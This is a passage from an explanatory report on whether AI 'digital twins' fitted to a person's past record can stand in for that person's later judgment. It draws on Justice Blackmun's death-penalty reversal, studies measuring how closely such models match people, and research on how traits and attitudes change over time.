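# Can a model trained on someone's past outputs stand in for their future judgment?

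## What it means for a model to stand in for a person

A personal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model fitted to one person's past outputs, such as interviews, survey answers, writings or choices, and then used to answer questions in that person's place. Many studies call it a digital twin. The person it copies is the principal, the material it learns from is the record, and the date the record ends is the cutoff. Some personal models only answer researchers' questions. A personal model that is allowed to act or decide for its principal, such as by casting a vote or accepting an offer, is a delegate.

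Drift is a lasting change in the principal's values or judgments after the cutoff, and a model whose record ends there has no direct evidence of it. This matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down in full what people want, and copying a person's judgment is one proposed substitute. If the copy keeps the old judgments, a system that relies on it will keep acting on views the principal has given up.

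### A judge who changed his answer

Harry Blackmun sat on the United States Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), five of the nine justices struck down the death penalty as the states then administered it. Blackmun dissented in an opinion he called "somewhat personal". He wrote that he abhorred the death penalty, doubted that it served any demonstrable purpose, and would vote against it "[w]ere I a legislator". He still voted to uphold it because he thought the choice belonged to legislatures and that judges should set aside their own preferences.

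Four years later, in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Court upheld new state laws that gave juries standards to guide their sentencing, which allowed executions to resume. Blackmun agreed with the result. In the same term, the Court struck down laws that made a death sentence mandatory for certain crimes, and Blackmun dissented, as Schapiro (2012) recounts in *A Sober Second Thought*. He had thus voted to keep a punishment he abhorred, even in the mandatory form he had criticised in *Furman* as regressive because it left no room for mercy.

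In February 1994 the Court voted eight to one not to hear the appeal of Bruce Callins, whom Texas had sentenced to death for killing a man during a robbery at a bar. Blackmun dissented, writing, "I no longer shall tinker with the machinery of death." *Callins v. Collins*, an edited text of the opinions by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes the dissent as a recantation of Blackmun's position in *Furman*. He gave experience as his reason. Courts had tried for twenty years to make death sentences both consistent from case to case and fair to each defendant as an individual, and he had concluded that every step toward consistency made them less fair. He added that race still influenced who would die, and that a system run by fallible people must wrongly kill some defendants.

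Suppose someone had built a personal model from Blackmun's opinions with a cutoff at the end of 1976, then asked it the *Callins* question. The simplest forecast is the persistence baseline, which predicts that a person will repeat their last known answer. Here it gives "uphold", and it would have done well for about a decade. Schapiro, a former Blackmun clerk, finds that Blackmun regularly upheld state sentencing schemes until the mid-1980s. In 1984 Blackmun wrote the Court's opinion allowing a judge to impose death after a jury had recommended life. There were exceptions, such as his 1978 vote against an Ohio statute on narrow grounds, but the change came in 1987. He dissented sharply that year in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, where the Court held that a study showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences did not make the state's system unconstitutional. By Schapiro's account, he dissented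 in every significant capital case from 1991 on.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a more sophisticated model could have beaten the baseline. In a related test on justices who sat between 2005 and 2025, language models scored each justice's earlier opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as deference to government against scepticism of it. Ten models then predicted, from this profile alone and without the justice's name, how the justice had answered the central yes-or-no question in a later case. Each case supplied one majority opinion and one dissent with opposite answers, so a model without a profile scored exactly 50%. With the profile, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%. On dissents alone, however, they averaged 40.6%, worse than chance, because they leaned heavily toward whatever the Court had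 decided. That tendency would probably have made *Callins*, a lone dissent, hard to predict.

A historical test on Blackmun himself would also have a hindsight problem, because the training data of present-day language models almost certainly includes text about *Callins*. A fair test would need a model whose training data all dated from 1976 or earlier, not just its record of Blackmun. Zheng and colleagues concede that their models may have memorized some of the decisions, even with names withheld.

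Blackmun's record up to 1976 did contain hints of the change. As an appeals judge in 1968, he wrote that he was "not personally convinced of the rightness of capital punishment", in a comment his fellow judges declined to join. That year he also held that whipping prisoners with a strap violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. In *Furman* he accepted that the amendment's meaning can develop with public opinion, and objected mainly to how suddenly his colleagues had decided that it had. A footnote to his dissent quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared keeping a society under its ancestors' institutions to making a grown man wear his boyhood coat.

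Blackmun had struggled with the issue since 1962 and had kept deferring to legislatures, so these passages also fit a judge who would never change his vote, even if they are easy to read as a forecast once the ending is known. A justice could also change his mind without leaving such a record. Blackmun believed in 1972 that he was perhaps the only sitting justice to have put his doubts on judicial record, yet according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Changing Views of Supreme Court Justices on the Death Penalty*, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens also upheld the new laws in 1976 and later came to oppose the penalty as the states applied it. A careful model in 1976 might have given a reversal a modest probability, but its best single answer would still have been "uphold", which was the wrong answer in 1994.

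### Predicting, tracking and deciding

Standing in for Blackmun could mean predicting his next vote, tracking the values he held at the time, or having the authority to cast the vote for him. People often treat these as the same, but a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

A model trained only on his votes from 1972 to 1985 would have predicted his next vote rather well, but anyone who used it to learn what he valued would have concluded that he approved of executions, which he never did. A model that predicted his votes from his statements that he abhorred the death penalty would have been right about his moral view but wrong about his votes in 1972 and 1976. To get both right, a model would have had to represent his abhorrence, his belief in judicial restraint, and the weight he gave to each when they conflicted.

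Authority is a separate matter again, as the history of the *Callins* dissent shows. *The Brains Behind Blackmun* (Garrow, 2005) reconstructs that history from the justice's private papers. In the summer of 1993 Schapiro, one of Blackmun's clerks, sent him a memo arguing that it was time to give up on a constitutional death penalty. Another clerk, Michelle Alexander, wrote the draft. She told Blackmun that she had struggled to adopt his "voice" and had tried to put herself in his shoes, but did not know in detail how his legal thinking had developed. Much like a personal model, she had to work out what he would now say from what he had written and lived through. She did it well enough for him to issue the result. Until he did, the draft had no authority as a justice's opinion, however exactly it matched his views, and releasing it without his consent would have been forgery.

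Garrow considers Blackmun's reliance on his clerks a scandalous abdication. Kobylka (2005), who was then finishing a biography of the justice, replied that having clerks carry out one's wishes is very different from handing them one's job. Blackmun ate breakfast with his clerks every day, and the files contain no record of those conversations. Kobylka is more convincing about who made the decisions. Garrow found no evidence that a clerk ever determined one of Blackmun's votes, and Schapiro began the memo by recalling doubts the justice had already voiced. The two largely agree about who did the writing, at least in the later years. This is a problem for anyone building a model from judicial opinions, because a record under one person's name can contain a good deal of other people's reasoning.

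### Moods, beliefs and values

When someone answers the same question differently, the cause may be a passing mood. A woman who has slept badly rates her job four out of ten on Monday, then seven on Thursday. Nothing lasting has changed, so it would have been a mistake to update a model of her based on Monday's answer.

The cause may instead be a changed belief about facts. Suppose a man stops buying a brand of eggs because he has learned that the hens never go outdoors, though he cares about hens as much as he did before. A model trained only on data from before he learned this would recommend the wrong eggs. It could correct the recommendation if someone supplied the missing fact, provided it had captured his concern for the hens and not merely his habit of buying the brand.

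A change in someone's values is harder to correct for than a missing fact. Someone who at twenty-five would have moved anywhere for a higher salary finds at forty that living near family matters more to them than money. They knew at twenty-five what salaries and families were, so there is no missing fact to give the model, and it needs new evidence from the person about what they value now.

Real changes of mind are rarely easy to classify as changes in belief or in values, and lawyers still interpret Blackmun's differently. *Justice Blackmun's Capital Punishment Jurisprudence* (Stewart, 1998) treats it largely as a change in belief. On this account, Blackmun was willing to defer to legislatures as long as he trusted the people who conducted capital trials to be conscientious. He stopped deferring when he concluded that error and misconduct were too common and that the federal courts, which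 had restricted their own review of state convictions, would no longer catch the mistakes in time. Justice Antonin Scalia, in his *Callins* opinion, complained that Blackmun had appealed to moral and personal perceptions and never to the text of the Constitution, which in Scalia's view clearly permits the death penalty. If Scalia is right, Blackmun had become more willing to let his conscience settle a case, which is closer to a change in values.

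Some of Blackmun's apparent movement may have come from changes in the Court, since a judge whose views stay the same will dissent more often as his colleagues' views move away from his. *Justice Blackmun and the "world out there"*, an article on his career, reports that he pointed to the Court's shift to the right during his years there, and it finds his positions strikingly consistent in many areas.

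Stewart's reading fits most of the evidence. Blackmun had put his doubts in writing by 1968 and his abhorrence by 1972, so *Callins* did not come from a new dislike of executions, and the reasons he gave in 1994 were mostly about how the system had performed. But he also seems to have changed his mind about how much restraint a judge owed. In 1972 he had insisted that the remedy lay with legislatures, while in 1994, as Schapiro notes, he quoted with approval a passage about the special duty of courts to hear those whom society would banish. If only his beliefs about the facts had changed, a model with his 1976 values might have reached his 1994 conclusion once it received the later history, but no amount of history would have been enough if he had also come to value restraint less.

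### How closely people match themselves

Researchers can measure the effect of moods by asking people the same questions twice, a short time apart. Retest agreement is the share of answers that stay the same. It falls short of 100% because people misread questions, are undecided between two options, or feel differently that day.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Among the personal models that worked from a prompt alone, the best were given each participant's interview and other survey answers, and they matched the participant's answers 72.8% of the time. The models fell 27 points short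 of a perfect score, but the participants fell about 20 points short, which leaves a gap of under 7 points to explain.

Retest agreement, the rate at which a person gives the same answer when asked again, is a benchmark for a model but not a strict limit. A model generally can't be expected to exceed it, because part of each answer depends on circumstances at the time that the record doesn't include. But suppose someone answers a question at random, saying yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that reproduced this variation perfectly would also match them 68% of the time, while a model that always answered yes would match them 80% of the time, because it leaves out the noise. No model could exceed 80% without knowing the person's state on the day.

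Some studies report a model's accuracy as a fraction of retest agreement, which is easy to misread. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues gave a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personality, explains that this meant the models were 85% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers, not that the models were right 85% of the time.

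The same paper stresses that the result is not longitudinal, meaning that it does not come from following people over the years. A mood can pass within two weeks, but a conviction usually takes longer to change. If someone had asked Blackmun twice within two weeks in 1976 whether the Constitution allowed the death penalty, he would very probably have said yes both times, giving perfect retest agreement on that question.

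## How a model of one person is built and how well it matches that person today

A model of a person is unlikely to track their changes of mind if it doesn't match what they think now. Since 2024, two research teams have tested how well such models match the current views of nearly three thousand Americans. One team's models come fairly close to predicting people's answers as well as people repeat their own, while the other's are barely more accurate than a guess from demographics such as age, sex and politics. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams asked and how they scored the answers.

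### From a record to an answer

Building a model of a person first requires a record of that person. Park and colleagues got theirs from a two-hour spoken interview, which an AI interviewer conducted using a script from the American Voices Project, a study that interviews Americans about their lives. The script had 99 questions, beginning with a request for the person's life story. After each reply, a language model determined whether to add a follow-up question, and the average interview included about 82 of these. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. They then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money.

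Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used only set questions in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each in four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. More than half the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on errors of judgment, and prices.

The simplest way to give a language model a person's record is to paste all of it into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A builder can also have a language model summarize the record first. If the record is too long for either, as decades of email might be, a search program can find the passages related to each new question and put only those in the prompt. Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself through further training. The builder can train it on the principal's own writing,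 so that it picks up their vocabulary and arguments, or on many other people's records paired with those people's answers, so that it learns to work out a person's answer from their record.

Park and colleagues mostly used the whole record. They told the model to answer exactly as one specific person would, and gave it the record and up to four survey questions with their answer options. The model had to answer each question with one of its options, word for word. If the record included survey answers, they first removed the ones the model was about to predict.

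Sometimes the interview states or implies the answer to a survey question. For example, a participant who has been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had a language model check 200 interviews against 150 survey questions. It found the answer stated outright for about 10% of the questions and either stated or implied for 41%. For the rest, a personal model has to predict the answer from its general knowledge of what such a person tends to think. On those questions, models with interviews still did 5 points better than models with only demographics.

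### A model built from a philosopher's books

In an early attempt, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had expected them to do much better. In a similar test, ordinary participants did little better than chance.

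GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The test also measured whether the answers resembled Dennett's, not whether he agreed with them. An answer can have his tone and favourite examples and still express a view he rejected. Dennett thought most of the model's answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense. He died in 2024, so nobody can check new answers with him.

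### Ways to score the match

When the principal has answered the same questions as the model, researchers can compare the two directly. The plainest measure is exact match:

exact match = questions where the model chose the person's own answer ÷ all questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, instead give partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

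The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the range is 4, so a model that is off by one point on average scores 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

The fraction of retest agreement that some studies report is, as a formula:

relative accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ people's retest agreement

By this measure, the best prompted model in the study by Park and colleagues scores 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92%. But always giving the most common answer in the sample, with no knowledge of the individual, would already score 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or about 75%.

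Correlation measures whether the model's answers rise and fall with the real ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the model's answers say almost nothing about whose real answers are higher. With h for the person's answer, m for the model's, and a bar for the average, the formula is:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) ÷ √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

A model can do well on accuracy and badly on correlation. Suppose eight people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 5, and their personal models predict the ratings:

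| Person | Own answer | Model's answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ella | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Farid | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grace | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hugo | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The average distance is 1, so accuracy with partial credit is 75%. A model that ignored everyone's record and always answered 4 would get the same score. Exact match is only 25%, since the models got two people right. The correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 12), or about 0.2.

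Researchers can calculate the correlation between models' answers and people's real answers across people or across questions. The correlation across people shows whether, on a given question, the models give higher answers for the people who really gave higher answers. The correlation across questions shows whether, for a given person, the model gives higher answers on the questions where that person did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two separately, and they can differ widely. In the money games that Park and colleagues ran, models given only demographics had a correlation of 0.56 across games, reflecting which games lead people to part with more money, but only 0.04 across people, reflecting almost nothing about which people are generous.

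### Attitudes, and choices with money at stake

In the November 2026 version of their study, Park and colleagues ran most of their models on Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. They scored the models by exact match on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after dropping 27 that nearly repeated an interview question. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells this kind of simulation, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

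| Basis for the answers | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics (age, gender, race, party, ideology) | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% |
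| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics alone were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and people's own consistency. The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that scored 69.0% before fine-tuning. It was fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, so a builder could not use this method for a question that nobody has answered yet. Fine-tuned on demographics alone, it reached only 62.2%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the personal records.

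The models did worse on social and moral questions than on questions about facts and behaviour. Participants repeated their answers to the social and moral questions 79% of the time. Models given only the interview matched those answers 65% of the time, four points better than models given demographics, and models given the survey answers as well reached 69%. On facts and behaviour, the models given both came within four points of the participants' own consistency. In the interviews, participants stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, and they stated a moral attitude outright 1% of the time.

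When a person hasn't stated a view, the model often has to infer it from their politics. The best clue to one participant's opinion of the death penalty was the remark "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". Inferences like this make people look more ideologically consistent than they are. Attitudes correlated with ideology at an average strength of 0.26 among participants and 0.38 among the models given interviews and surveys.

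In the money games, models given interviews and surveys did no better than models given demographics. In one game, a participant decides how much of $5 to give to another participant. In another, four people each decide how much of their own $4 to put in a shared pot, which the researchers double and split equally. With choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, models with demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and models with interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

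Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but may not capture how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. The language model's defaults also carry over into the personal models. With no information about anyone, the language model sent half its money to the other player in a trust game. The personal models also sent about half on average, whereas participants sent 68%.

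This is a bad sign for delegates, which have to make choices and not just answer surveys. Still, games with strangers for a few dollars are a narrow sample of the choices people make. Choices in these games are also hard for anyone to predict, because people often change them. In a subsample of 200, participants made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time.

### Nineteen new studies

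In a harder test, Peng and colleagues built personal models from the *Twin-2K-500* records, then invited the same people back for 19 further studies, many with new materials. With 1,784 participants, the studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with each person's full record in the prompt. Accuracy here includes partial credit, and the correlation is across people.

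| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the models more than 500 of a person's answers produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy over giving them 14 demographic facts, but it did help them rank people. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The models became much better at telling who felt less in control than others, but their predictions were hardly any closer to what each person had said.

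Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. They also tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero still did best overall, with a correlation of only 0.232. All of these models are older than the one Park and colleagues used, so a current model might do better.

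Many of the errors were systematic. The models were more likely than the people they modeled to rate others as fair and trustworthy, and their answers were more favorable to hiring by algorithm. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when those people got them wrong. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which is a problem for modeling a person's values.

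### Answers that bunch together

For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the models' answers varied less from person to person than the real answers did. Peng and colleagues treat this compressed variance as a sign that the models stay too close to the language model's default answer. On average, a model with a full record gave answers closer to those of a model with no information about anyone than to those of the person it modeled.

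Some compression is expected even in good predictions, because keeping uncertain guesses near the average minimizes squared error. In the ideal case, the spread of the predictions equals the spread of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. Adding random noise could make a model's predictions vary as much as people's real answers, but it would make them less accurate for each person.

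In the study by Park and colleagues, the spread of the models' answers was 0.70 of the spread among participants when the models had only demographics, and 0.87 when they had interviews and surveys. The figure was 0.85 for a conventional statistical method that learned from other participants' survey answers. So the models with rich records compressed the spread no more than an ordinary predictor did, but the models with only demographics clearly compressed it more.

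Compression still misrepresents people with unusual views. In the invented table, Dev rates tradition 2 out of 5 and his model rates it 4. If his model acted for him, it would defend a tradition he cares little about. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests for this pattern by checking whether a model's error depends on the person's own answer. If the models pull everyone toward the middle, their answers will be too low for people at the top of the scale and too high for people at the bottom.

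### Why the two results look so different

The accuracy figure of 0.748 includes partial credit, while the 72.8% counts only exact matches, so the two aren't directly comparable. Random answers score 0.629 on the first measure and 35% on the second. Peng and colleagues also note that their correlation is across people, while the much higher one in the first version of Park and colleagues' study was across questions. The 2026 version of that study includes both kinds. For personality, the models given interviews had a correlation of 0.83 across traits but only 0.56 across people.

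However, scoring can't be the whole explanation. On survey questions with ordered answers, the models given interviews and surveys still had a correlation of 0.64 across people. That figure estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, so it tends to be higher than a plain correlation, but it is well above 0.2.

The choice of language model probably isn't the main reason either. Park and colleagues also ran their tests on the older GPT-4o. Scores were about four points lower, but using the interview instead of demographics still raised them by nine points, the same as with GPT-4.1.

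The most likely reason is that the two studies differed in how closely their questions resembled the record. In the study by Park and colleagues, a participant's other survey answers stated or implied the answer to 55% of the questions. For instance, a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could read their view of sex between young teenagers. Peng and colleagues asked about things that personality tests and reasoning puzzles reveal much less about. They also trained a conventional statistical method on the full records and up to 650 people's real answers to each question. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29, so the records may have held little information about these outcomes.

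The money games support this explanation. With the same participants and language model, the correlation across people fell from 0.64 on survey attitudes to 0.11 on the games, and the interviews contained almost nothing about how anyone would play. A question that someone first faces years after the cutoff may well be more like the new studies than like more questions from the same survey.

### What a richer record adds

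A model can be nearly as accurate with much less material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the way people spoke contributed little. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth the length of the full record worked about as well.

The topics a record covers seem to matter more than its length. Interviews gave better predictions about work, background and religion, while survey answers did better on gender, sexuality, family and confidence in institutions. Combining the two added about three points over either alone. An hour of direct questions about someone's moral views would therefore probably improve a model of those views more than another hour of life story.

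*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which also uses the Twin-2K-500 data, raises the question of whether such a model predicts enough of the variation in people's answers to justify the cost of collecting their data and running the model.

At least for survey attitudes, most of the gap between the models and a perfect match reflects real differences between people that the models failed to capture, rather than noise in people's own answers. Researchers can estimate the correlation without that noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of each side's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. For the models with interviews and surveys, this raised the correlation on ordered questions from 0.64 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

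## How much people's traits, values and judgments change

Even a model that matched its principal perfectly at the cutoff would get worse as the principal changed. How quickly it got worse would depend on what it had to predict. Adults' personality traits shift slowly, and most changes in people's answers to opinion surveys don't last, but Supreme Court justices' views have often changed a lot over their careers. There is much less evidence on values and moral judgments, which matter most for a delegate.

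### Three kinds of change

Suppose four people rate how much career success matters to them, from 0 to 10, when they are 30. Each has a personal model that learns this rating and goes on predicting it. By the time they are 50, their real ratings could have changed in three ways:

| | At 30 | At 50, if everyone shifts together | At 50, if people swap places | At 50, if people change by different amounts |
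|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Jonas | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Kemi | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leo | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Group average | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Correlation with ratings at 30 | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| Models' average error | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error after correcting for the group's shift | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone shifts together, all four models are wrong by two points, but the error is easy to fix. A builder can survey other 50-year-olds, find that ratings fall by two points on average, and subtract two from every prediction. Psychologists call this shift in a group's average "mean-level change."

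If people swap places, the models are just as wrong, but a survey of the group would not reveal the error because the average is still 5. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another, and researchers usually measure it as the correlation between the first and second sets of scores.

In the last column, everyone keeps the same rank, but Ines's score hasn't changed, while Jonas's and Kemi's have each dropped three points. Subtracting two from every prediction halves the average error but makes Ines's model less accurate.

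Changes in how people rank relative to one another do the most harm to a personal model, because repairing it requires new evidence from each person. But a high correlation between people's old and new scores doesn't prove that an old model is still accurate. If everyone's score shifts by the same amount, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong.

### Personality in adulthood

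Researchers have followed personality traits for longer than almost anything else about people's minds. Most of the long-term evidence concerns the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits describe such things as how sociable or anxious someone is, but a delegate would need to know what its principal values.

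*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, combines studies published since 2005, with rank-order data on 178,503 people and mean-level data on 242,542. Rank-order stability rose through early life, with little sign of any increase after age 25. Average trait levels moved toward greater maturity, and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, rose throughout life. Narrow aspects of personality were less stable than the broad traits. This is a problem for personal models because most questions put to them are narrower than a trait.

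The correlation also falls as the gap between tests grows. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, a study of about 200 students, it averaged 0.68 between the first and third years of training and 0.69 between the third and sixth, but 0.56 between the first and sixth. Over the full period, agreeableness had the lowest correlation, 0.50, and its average rose the most, by 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are). So the students became more agreeable as a group, and many of them also moved up or down in agreeableness relative to the others.

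Some of this movement is temporary. In a blog post, the psychologist Schimmack analysed a German survey that measured the same people's personalities four times between 2005 and 2017. After correction for measurement error, about two-thirds of the differences between people were fixed over the period. The remaining third came from influences that faded, with roughly 30% of a change still present four years later. If this is right, a model that accurately captured an adult's traits would lose some accuracy in the first few years and little after that.

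Schimmack also found no steady trend in the averages, and concluded that the case for personality growth in adulthood is weak. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used eight panels with 166,971 people, including the same German one, to estimate average scores from age 15 to 90. The Big Five changed about as much over the lifespan as life satisfaction, self-rated health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The findings may differ partly because Schimmack pooled adults of all ages, so rises at one age could cancel falls at another. Wright and colleagues studied only mean-level change, which someone building a model could correct for with data from other people.

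Stability may also decline late in life. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (*The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, 2022) followed 15,465 Australians and 21,777 Germans and compared their scores over gaps of four, eight and twelve years. In Australia, rank-order stability clearly increased until midlife and fell after about 50. The German results were more mixed but generally fitted the same pattern. Changes in health accounted for the late decline. Other researchers may have missed it because people who fall ill tend to drop out of studies, leaving those whose personalities have changed least. A model of a 75-year-old may therefore go out of date faster than a model of a 45-year-old, particularly if the principal becomes ill.

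People also differ in how much they change. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* combines 229 studies of 230,492 people and finds significant differences in change at every age. These differences were largest in childhood and shrank in young adulthood. Among traits, they were largest for neuroticism and smallest for openness and agreeableness. They also kept growing with longer follow-ups, which is evidence against theories that each person's traits return to a set point, because the differences would then stop growing. The average rate of change is therefore a poor guide to how out of date a model of any one person is.

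### Fifty years, and sixty-three

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) is the longest comparison of people's descriptions of themselves, running from high school to retirement. It followed 1,795 Americans who completed a personality questionnaire as students in 1960 and a shorter version 50 years later. Across ten traits, the average correlation between the earlier and later scores was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected figure ranged from 0.13 for impulsiveness to 0.43 for "mature personality", which covers getting work done and accepting responsibility.

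A correlation of 0.31 is a weak basis for prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, the more sociable of two randomly chosen teenagers has about a 60% chance of still being the more sociable at 66, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Average scores also moved a good deal, by 0.63 of a standard deviation per trait, almost all of it toward maturity. Damian and colleagues warn that this figure could be somewhat too high, because the 1960 data don't distinguish a skipped question from a score of zero. They also counted how many people had changed by more than retest noise would plausibly produce. Chance alone would produce about 5% on any trait. The actual share ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the trait and averaged about 40%, so on a typical trait most people had not measurably changed in half a century.

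Damian and colleagues also ranked the ten traits from strongest to weakest for each person at both ages and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.37. But most people have similar rankings, and when the researchers subtracted the average person's scores, the correlation fell to 0.17. Much of the stability therefore came from what these people had in common with everyone else, which a language model can guess without any record of them.

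*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found even less stability. Around 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, such as perseverance and conscientiousness. Of these pupils, 174 rated themselves on the same scales in 2013 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the six characteristics showed a significant positive correlation between the teachers' ratings and the later ones. A more elaborate statistical model, meant to remove differences between kinds of rater, did find some stability in steadiness of mood (0.26) and possibly in conscientiousness (0.22), with wide margins of error.

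Harris and colleagues suggest that personality changes gradually throughout life, so that after 63 years little of people's original ranking relative to one another may remain. Damian and colleagues attribute this result to the method, which used a single rating of each characteristic each time, first from a teacher and later from the participant or a friend. A difference between the two ratings could mean that the person had changed or that different raters saw them differently.

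The method probably explains most of it. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with the ratings their friends and relatives gave at the same time. If teachers' ratings match self-ratings about as loosely, and true stability is the 0.31 that Damian and colleagues found, the correlation over 63 years should be between 0.31 × 0.26 and 0.31 × 0.48, or 0.08 to 0.15. With so few participants, the margin of error was about ±0.15, so a correlation of that size could easily have gone undetected.

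Both studies start in adolescence, when personality changes quickly, but most principals will be adults. Harris and colleagues cite an older study that followed 99 men for 30 years, from middle age to an average age of 77. Correlations between the men's earlier and later scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across 13 personality scales, well above what either adolescent study found.

### Attitudes and values

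In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. This doesn't necessarily mean many individuals changed their minds, because public opinion also shifts when older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

To find out how often individuals change, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of how people arrive at an answer. In the first, which they call active updating, people start from their previous answer and adjust it:

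answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the second, the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed position and only depart from it temporarily:

answer now = settled position + temporary influences

Active updating and settled positions lead to different forecasts. Suppose a man agrees in 2006 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, then disagrees in 2008. If he actively updates, the best forecast for 2010 is that he will disagree again, and his 2006 answer no longer matters. If he has a settled position, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best forecast lies between them. Telling the two patterns apart requires at least three answers from the same person.

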